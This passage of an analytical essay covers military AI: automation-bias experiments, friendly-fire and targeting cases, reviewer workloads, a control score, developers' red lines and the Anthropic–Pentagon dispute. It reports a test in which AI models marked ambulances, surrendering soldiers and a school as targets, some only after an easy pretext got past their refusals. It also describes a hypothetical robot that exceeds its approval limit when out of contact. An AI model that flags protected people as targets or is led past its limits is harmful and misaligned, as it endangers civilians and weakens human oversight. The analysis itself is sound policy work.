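The obvious fix for the town search is to require the drones to get a person's approval before they act. Whether this helps depends on the people who review the requests. They might approve too many because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. They might also reject good advice because it came from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

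Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters told them that the adviser's extensive testing and training was either complete or still under way, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

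Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a little more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Skill at the task also made a difference. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than a quarter of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with a perfect score.

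These figures measure how much people relied on advice, not whether they relied on it too much. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and with only two possible answers, random guessing would have got 2.5 on average. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to an extensively tested system.

A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), comes closer to measuring the error itself. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier sample who did the same task, were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see that the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent.

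Those percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so they would understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. When Kahn and colleagues restricted their statistical model to rounds with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time. This figure is harder to interpret, because they counted any failure to switch as a rejection, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

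The cadets' advantage may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suspect, but the experiment cannot show this. Cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent right against 52 per cent for the other group, although their advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became part of ordinary life in that time.

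I expect the supervisor of a real weapon to do worse than this, if the psychology carries over at all. The survey took a median of twelve minutes, and nobody could die. A reviewer in a war may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one, and an earlier research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better software could therefore make fewer errors but leave people worse at catching them. The experiment also tested only whether people follow bad advice, while a supervisor on the loop is more likely to err by doing nothing as the machine goes ahead.

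### Patriot and Lavender

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures: the automated tracking failed, as did the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and the army routinely left the system on its automatic settings. People with the authority to stop the attack were present throughout, but when a screen shows an incoming missile and the crew has only moments to act, they can do little with that authority unless they have another source of information. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so nearly every aircraft in the sky was friendly, which made false alarms more dangerous.

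The Patriot is evidence against treating missile defence as the easy part of the problem. It is the same kind of weapon as the ship's gun, and it failed because friendly aircraft were flying where it was scanning for missiles. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, group such air-defence accidents with crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot and of Boeing and Airbus airliners.

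People can also cause deaths by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Requiring people always to override the machine would therefore be no safer than requiring them always to follow it.

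The best-known account of hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a decision-support system that marks people as suspected militants. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man marked because he had the same name as a militant.

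The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also think the story of checks lasting seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

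It is hard for outsiders to tell which account is right, because the officers spoke anonymously and the military has an interest in the answer. A rule requiring independent verification also doesn't show how long verification took on a busy night. But the two accounts put any fault in different places. If reviewers approved names with little checking, more time and better training might have helped. But if commanders knowingly accepted a certain share of wrong names, the same people would have died however well the reviewers did their job.

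### One reviewer and a hundred drones

If a person had to approve every strike in the town example, and each of the 100 drones proposed one target every five minutes, the drones would together produce a proposal every three seconds. A single reviewer would have three seconds for each. If a proper review took one minute, the commander would need 20 reviewers. More generally, if *N* drones each propose a target every *T* seconds and a review takes *r* seconds, the commander needs *Nr*/*T* reviewers.

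Twenty reviewers is a minimum, because it assumes that proposals arrive evenly and that nobody pauses. A real swarm would produce a burst of proposals when it reached the market square. With 25 reviewers, each would be busy 80 per cent of the time, and the army would need 75 people to staff the 25 desks around the clock in eight-hour shifts. They would face 28,800 proposals in the day, many of them repeat sightings of the same residents. If each check took 20 seconds, seven reviewers could keep up, so an army short of staff would be tempted to shorten the checks.

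Armies often buy targeting software to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That is an impressive gain if the software has taken over the drudgery of collecting and sorting data. But if some of the people no longer needed also questioned whether a target was the right one, the army has lost some of that scrutiny, which the comparison doesn't measure.

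A commander can also use the formula to work out how many drones the available reviewers can handle. Ten reviewers who take a minute per target can handle 50 drones at this rate, so the commander could send 50 drones, or have each drone propose targets half as often. In practice, the ICRC's limit on scale means that the number of drones that may attack depends on how many people are available to consider the targets.

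Even a full minute of review helps little if reviewers see only the picture that misled the software. In the earlier example of a town with 50 fighters, the software wrongly flagged 199 people. If reviewers let wrong flags through as often as the civilians in the West Point study followed wrong advice, about 36 of the 199 would still die. At the cadets' rate, about 17 would. Neither rate comes from anything like a town at war, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the problem. Reviewers would save most of the bystanders if they checked carefully, but almost none if they approved nearly every flag.

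Having 20 reviewers matters for more than accuracy. If the drones were hunting the government's opponents, 20 people could see what was happening, and any of them might refuse to approve a strike or might tell others about it later. But human control only gives people the chance to refuse. An officer who knows that a crowd is peaceful and has an hour to think can still approve every shot, and the weapon would be fully under human control.

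### The case against requiring it

The American government, which prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", has criticized the phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and vague. Liu and Xu agree that it has no generally accepted definition, and add that different parties use different words to stress their own concerns. A vague standard is also easy to abuse, because a government whose reviewers get three seconds per target can still say that a human approves every strike.

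Defenders of the phrase can reply that the laws of war already depend on similarly vague terms. An attack must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. As Article 36 pointed out, the law does not define when harm becomes excessive, yet military lawyers still apply the rule. A vague standard can also settle clear cases, such as the unsupervised swarm over the town. This seems a good defence of the phrase as a principle, but a rule that inspectors have to enforce would work better with measurable limits, such as a maximum area, a maximum number of hours or a minimum time per review.

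Speed is a more serious difficulty. When missiles are seconds from hitting a ship, waiting for a person to approve each defensive shot could mean losing the ship. Hepworth and colleagues apply the point to war in general, arguing that armies want AI so that they can decide faster than the enemy, and that they lose this advantage under direct human control. Jamming adds to the problem, because a drone that needs permission to fire cannot attack once the enemy has cut its link to the operator.

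The argument from speed is fairly easy to answer for missile defence, because the accounts described above allow a crew to decide in advance to switch on automatic fire for a short time in a known place. It is harder to answer for attacks. An army that turns its drones back when they lose contact will sometimes let a rocket launcher escape, and its own soldiers may die as a result. Supporters of human control should admit this and argue that the risk is justified where civilians are present. The argument is weakest for use against a country's own people, because police commanders facing a crowd usually have minutes or hours to decide whether to use force.

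Another group of critics accepts that people must be in charge but thinks campaigners look for control in the wrong place. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has shown how armies spread control over the whole targeting process, from choosing aims to choosing weapons, so that the person at the trigger may decide little. Hepworth and colleagues go further and propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, a tradition rooted in the Prussian army, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and leaves subordinates to work out the rest. The machine would take the subordinate's place. Like the ICRC, they hold that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

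Their illustration is an invented mission in which a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander picks a sheltered route and instructs the robot to request approval before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The robot's request does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of this halfway through and approves it.

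This is a sensible way to run an ambulance, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a strike. The robot exceeded its limit because it could not reach anyone, which is when a limit matters most, and a commander can approve a detour afterwards but cannot undo a death. The analogy with subordinates also fails because a lieutenant shares the commander's training, knows the law, can be put on trial, and may decide that an order is criminal. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust on which mission command depends does not apply to machines. They propose instead to build legal and ethical limits into the machine's choices, but leave open how to do this reliably.

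Still, they are right that much of what determines whether a weapon kills the wrong people happens before launch, and a law that covered only the final decision to fire would miss this. It makes more sense to require both tight limits set by commanders and a person who can check and stop an attack wherever bystanders might be near than to rely on good orders alone.

### An attempt to put a number on control

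If vagueness is the complaint, a score might seem to be the cure. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, devised one for cyber weapons, meaning software that chooses its own targets on computer networks. They rate from 0 to 1 how well the state that uses the weapon understands it, can predict what it will do, can override it, has time to step in, and can audit its actions afterwards. The total is a weighted average:

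*score* = 0.25 × *understand* + 0.25 × *predict* + 0.30 × *override* + 0.10 × *time* + 0.10 × *audit*

The pass mark is 0.70π + 0.30(1 − 1/*R*), where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With *R* set at 15, the pass mark rises from 0.875 when π is 0.85 to 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven cyber operations that governments or security companies have attributed to states. NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, scored 0.23, and the highest score was 0.66. Only an imaginary defensive system, designed to be well governed, passed the lower mark of 0.875, with a score of 0.91.

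The failures are better supported than the one pass, which went to an imaginary system. Each of the eleven operations fell short on all five measures, so it would fail however the measures were weighted. But when Nayak and colleagues had three copies of a language model score the cases independently, all three gave the imaginary system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the passing mark. They call the pass the weakest claim in their paper.

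They also acknowledge that the weights are illustrative. They found no published survey of experts that would support these numbers, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. The choice of weights can determine whether a weapon passes. A weapon that is perfect except that it gives people no time to step in scores 0.90 and passes the 0.875 mark. If all five weights were 0.20, the same weapon would score 0.80 against a mark of about 0.87 and fail.

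Nayak and colleagues guard against this by also requiring a weapon to reach a minimum on each measure separately. That is a better test, but any weapon that passes it will also reach the required total, so the weights no longer affect the result. They suggest a panel of experts as the next step, but this wouldn't make the weights less arbitrary. It would show how much review time experts are willing to trade for better records, not whether the trade makes sense. Often it doesn't, because a reviewer with three seconds per target is not in control of the drones, however complete the log of what they did.

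## Why some AI developers refuse to power fully autonomous weapons

The companies that build the most capable language models sell them to armed forces for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, but several of them say they will not let a model direct autonomous weapons. People in the industry call this a red line, meaning a use that the developer will not permit for any customer. These companies do not object to military work in general. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

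Developers and their supporters give four reasons for refusing to power fully autonomous weapons. They say that today's models make too many mistakes, that machines lack the judgment of soldiers, that nobody can be held accountable for what the weapons do, and that a few people could command an army without anyone else's consent. They often fail to distinguish these reasons, although better technology would remove some and make another more serious.

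### Which reasons would outlast better technology

A test by the American evaluation firm Vals AI supports the complaint about mistakes. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, researchers showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medical staff, and several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. On satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, Opus 5.5 marked a school next to a military compound in 69 per cent of its responses. OpenAI's three models never marked it. This suggests that the error is avoidable, though OpenAI's models may have avoided it by declining the task rather than by identifying targets more accurately.

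Engineers can measure and reduce such errors. If a model made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers did in a fair test, this reason for refusing would no longer hold. It also applies mainly to large general-purpose models. The small recognition programs that guide drones in Ukraine come from other suppliers, so a language-model company's refusal does not affect them.

The argument from soldiers' judgment is partly about perception. A soldier may see that a man in a doorway is holding a crutch and not a rifle, and better software could learn to see this too. But a soldier may also recognize that people in the street are peaceful protesters and refuse to shoot them. A developer could train a model to reject unlawful orders, but a government that controlled the model could retrain it or buy a more obedient one. Technical progress does not make such refusals more likely, because the weapon's owner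 decides whether to allow them. Soldiers' judgment is a real safeguard but not a dependable one, since soldiers have carried out many criminal orders.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about accountability in 2007. He held that nobody can fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, since the programmer did not choose the victim, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. As described earlier, the ICRC answers that the people who launch the weapon remain responsible. That principle is right, but it may be hard to apply in court. Suppose a drone mistakes a row of wedding cars for a military convoy and attacks it. The commander can blame the army's tests, the army can blame the manufacturer's assurances, and the manufacturer can blame the commander's choice of target profile.

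A legislature could close much of this gap by requiring the state to pay for every wrongful death and holding a named officer responsible for each launch. Better technology would keep records that make an attack easier to reconstruct, but it would also make errors rarer, and so make it harder to prove that anyone should have foreseen a particular one. The problem therefore needs a legal remedy more than a technical one, though even good laws help little if the government that ordered the attack also controls the prosecutors.

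The fear that a few people could command an army grows as the weapons improve, because an unreliable drone army is of little use to anyone who wants to seize power. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports Amodei's March 2026 warning that one person might command ten million drones. At the earlier example's rate of 20 reviewers for 100 drones, that army would need two million reviewers. If review were not required, the government would not need to persuade any of them.

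An army of ten million drones would still need people to build, arm, charge and repair it, and those workers could refuse as well. How much this reason matters therefore depends on how much of that work machines take over. But a mechanic who changes a drone's battery may not know where it will fly next, which makes it harder to refuse at the right moment.

A developer worried only about mistakes should therefore be willing to sell once the tests go well, but one worried about concentrated power should then become more reluctant, unless the law has changed.

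### Anthropic's position in three texts

Anthropic has emphasized different reasons at different times. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* named four tools that could help a government seize power or repress its people: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home "entirely illegitimate". He found autonomous weapons a harder case because democracies can legitimately use them to defend themselves, as he thought Ukraine and Taiwan might need to. He wanted great caution and strong safeguards rather than a ban. His main fear was that a drone army would need too few people, or "fingers on the button", to operate it. He also suggested that some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity.

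Amodei gave a different reason in his February 26 statement on the talks with the Pentagon. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that the best current models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the weapons more reliable, but it had not accepted. He did not mention the fear of a few people commanding an army, except perhaps in his remark that the weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

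In the same statement, he called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would hold however well the software worked. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was about what is safe today, and his company offered to help fix their defects, so it was not rejecting the weapons in principle.

In the third text, his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again warned that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to. He proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, by police as well as soldiers, because he saw no justification for using them against Americans. He still saw a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, provided that the weapons were accountable to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers.

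Critics describe Anthropic's line as a "not yet" rather than a moral limit. The texts support this reading for war abroad, because Anthropic's refusal depends on reliability and oversight, which could both change, and the company has not published a standard for deciding when a weapon meets these conditions. Amodei's position on use at home has no time limit, but he stated it as advice to lawmakers, not as a term of sale. A drone that an army buys to defend its borders can usually also fly over its own cities. If Anthropic ever agreed to power weapons for use abroad, the ban at home would therefore depend on a law that does not exist or a contract clause that someone would have to enforce.

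A company that calls its refusal a "not yet" can still be sincere, and can lose a lot of money over a limit that it expects to lift one day. The blogger thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* responded to the January essay by arguing that lines have to be drawn somewhere and that drawing them has to hurt if it is going to work. Anthropic's line did hurt it a few weeks later, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company estimates it has lost billions of dollars in business.

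Two other critics, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have accused Anthropic of stoking fear to bring about regulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. LeCun thinks such regulation would mainly burden Anthropic's open-model competitors. Amodei rejects the accusation. Even if it were true, the weapons could still be unreliable, and a drone army could still obey a criminal order.

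Anthropic's newer rules seem to go further than the February statement. NDTV reports that rules announced on October 8 bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting, fire control or engagement, or to weaponize drones. That would also rule out work on many weapons that keep a person in the loop. The rules may not apply unchanged to a military contract, because Anthropic has previously adapted its usage policy for government customers.

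### What other developers' terms permit

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon the day after Amodei's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of the company's red lines. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and stops it from putting them in charge of autonomous weapons only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control". The directive cited in the contract asks for appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon has been ordered to rewrite it.

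OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) disputes this, arguing that American courts read "lawful" as lawful at the time of use. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), for example, savings banks had promised to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court took this to include statutes Congress passed later. Companies that want a contract to follow the law as it stood at signing usually need a special clause, and OpenAI has published none.

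The court cases are weaker evidence than the contract's wording. They mostly concern new laws that forbade something a contract had promised, whereas the worry here is that the Pentagon will relax its rules. The Pentagon could lawfully keep a promise to follow stricter rules than it has to, but it does not appear to have made one, because the published text merely describes the 2023 directive. Howard and Versweyveld also quote the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who points out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Unpublished parts of the contract may be stricter, though OpenAI had a strong incentive to publish the strictest terms.

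On March 2, OpenAI added clearer language on domestic surveillance, but its published update does not mention weapons. In July it published principles that again bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI also says that companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

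In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google adopted a much broader rule, promising not to build weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika said at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

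In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose" on classified networks, according to The Next Web. More than 580 employees had asked its chief executive to refuse such a deal. The parties agreed that the models are not intended, and should not be used, for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Google and OpenAI both describe their limits as red lines, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Alex Turner, a scientist at Google's AI laboratory, called Google's terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

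The word "appropriate" matters most in Google's clause, because the contract does not seem to define it and the Pentagon makes the operational decisions. However, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Tom's Hardware. Leaving the contest seems to have been a firmer limit than anything in the contract Google signed.

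xAI, Elon Musk's company, has also given the Pentagon broad access for classified work, Tom's Hardware reports. Musk had signed a 2018 pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, as had Hassabis. Such a pledge by individuals doesn't bind the companies they run, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, China's Unitree and four other robotics companies promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The pledge is broader than the AI companies' red lines in that it covers human-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones. But a buyer can still attach a gun to a robot sold for inspecting factories.

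Anduril builds weapons openly and considers refusing to do so the greater moral failure. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, often points out that a land mine cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank, and he sees no virtue in keeping it if a smarter weapon can. He also argues that large numbers of autonomous weapons could deter China from invading Taiwan and keep soldiers out of danger. The comparison with mines is quite a good answer to the objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable. It does not address the objection that they concentrate power, because a government could use the same ability to target protesters and spare the police.

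### How developers enforce a red line, and where enforcement fails

A developer's simplest method of restricting how its models are used is a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that customers accept. It works if customers are honest or the developer can see what they do. On classified networks, the developer may see very little. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models on those networks, and he dismissed the guardrails in Google's agreement as public relations.

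A contract clause gives the developer a legal remedy for a breach, but the developer still has to find out about the breach. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. Ending the contract might stop later misuse, but not an attack that has already happened, and a company that depends on government revenue may hesitate to do it.

Intermediaries make enforcement harder. The Decoder reports that Claude reached classified networks partly through Palantir, a data-analysis company. In such arrangements, the developer has a contract with the intermediary, which has its own contract with the government. Unless each contract includes the developer's ban on fully autonomous weapons, the final user may never have agreed to it. Even if every contract includes the ban, the developer may see only the intermediary's requests to sort pictures of vehicles, without learning whether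 the answers go to an analyst or a drone.

Developers can also train a model to refuse. This training still applies on networks the developer cannot monitor, but it is unreliable. In the Vals AI test, most models marked targets when simply asked, and most of the others did so when given an easy pretext. NDTV reports that the share of satellite responses in which Anthropic's model marked at least one target rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 92 per cent with Opus 5.5. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and promised more safeguards. The increase is awkward for a company that spent much of that period defending its red line against the Pentagon, although marking a picture is not the same as firing a weapon.

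Training can also make a model refuse too much. A model that refuses everything to do with targets would be useless for checking whether a planned strike might hit a hospital. A customer with full control over a copy of the model can often remove its refusals with further training.

Controlling where a model runs is the strongest of these methods. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, on remote servers rather than on drones. This lets it screen requests with classifiers (programs that detect forbidden uses) and have its own staff with security clearances help oversee the work. OpenAI argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device.

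That is plausible for the last seconds of an attack, when jamming may cut the connection, but less so for the earlier steps. A model in the cloud could choose targets from recent satellite images and send each drone a location and a target profile before launch, and small programs on board could do the rest. If nobody reviewed the targets, the weapon would be fully autonomous even though the language model ran only in a data centre. Classifiers might catch this, but only if OpenAI can see enough of the system to recognize it. Developers who publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, give up this control altogether, since anyone can then run a copy.

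Better enforcement also makes a supplier less attractive to an army. If a company can see every request and switch off its model during an operation, commanders will want to know when it might do so.

### The argument against company vetoes

Amodei accepts that governments, not private companies, make military decisions, and his opponents think this concedes the main point. Voters choose a government, legislatures fund and investigate it, and courts can rule against it. An AI company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. If they decide which weapons a country may have, a few unelected people hold power over national defence that nobody gave them. Amodei himself lists AI companies among the groups that might misuse powerful AI, so by his own account their judgment needs checks too.

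Critics also object on practical grounds that an army buys from thousands of suppliers and could hardly fight if each attached its own rules on the use of force. The wording of red lines can be disputed, and a commander under fire cannot call a company's lawyers to ask whether an automatic drone defence is a "fully autonomous weapon". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms exclude battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". On this view, Congress should decide, after a public debate, which weapons are too dangerous, and suppliers should follow the law.

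The last argument against refusing is that it achieves little. Russia may already have deployed a loitering munition that selects its own targets, and China is unlikely to hold back because an American company does. If democracies go without such weapons, their soldiers may face them anyway. Other American companies will also take the work. In September 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed that 90 per cent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic. The Pentagon's AI chief has said he wants to avoid depending on any single vendor, so the next refusal may matter even less.

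Much of this is persuasive, but a developer's refusal to sell doesn't prevent the government from hiring a competitor, building its own system or asking the legislature for new powers. The objection is stronger against a supplier that accepts a contract and cuts off service during a war than against one that states its limits before signing. A refusal can also give legislators some time and make them aware of an issue to debate that the Pentagon's secrecy might otherwise conceal.

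The appeal to elected government is weakest when the weapons are for use at home. People trust an elected government with force largely because they can vote it out, and a government that uses drones against its opponents may be trying to prevent that. The argument about rivals doesn't help here either, because China gains no military advantage if American police lack drones that choose which protesters to shoot. This supports the distinction Amodei drew in June between defence abroad and use at home. But it supports a law, which would bind every supplier, more than it supports leaving the matter to companies.

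### What people in nine countries think

If elected governments should decide, their voters' views matter. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in January 2026, before the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon became a major public issue. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

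The fully autonomous system was the least popular in every country, and support fell most sharply when a system combined lethal force with the absence of a person. Even so, most publics did not clearly reject it. The average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4, which fits the British result.) Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people in the same country.

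Jungherr and colleagues found that belief in AI's benefits to society was the strongest predictor they measured of support for military AI. A one-point increase in that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support overall. People with more hawkish views on the use of force were also more supportive. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support across the six uses combined, but it clearly predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system.

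People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that some respondents may want the technology because they think it is powerful and expect other countries to build it, though they cannot confirm this from the survey. If they are right, warnings about powerful AI do not necessarily turn people against military uses and might even increase support for them.

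Developers can point out that the use they refuse to support is the one people like least, while governments can point out that opposition to it is far from overwhelming. But the question described a defensive weapon that attacks enemy units on a battlefield. People might answer very differently about an offensive weapon, or about one that their own government could deploy in their streets.

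## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up its two red lines, which rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The company refused, the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon a month later.

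### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Lin set out the undisputed history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to enforce these limits, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

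In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a term letting the department and its contractors use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft wording by email. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

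By then, the Pentagon had another grievance, which arose from the January 3 operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, says that Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's own technology in the operation. Michael later wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

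Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Under that 1950 law, the president can require companies to prioritize orders needed for national defence.

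Lin pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treats it as a danger to it. A defender of Hegseth could answer that a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, and that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that depends on it. But the Pentagon soon claimed that Anthropic might tamper with its model, and it would make little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the military. Hegseth went ahead with the designation instead.

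### The refusal and the designations

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post at 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Soon afterwards, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered even an accounting tool with no connection to defence. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

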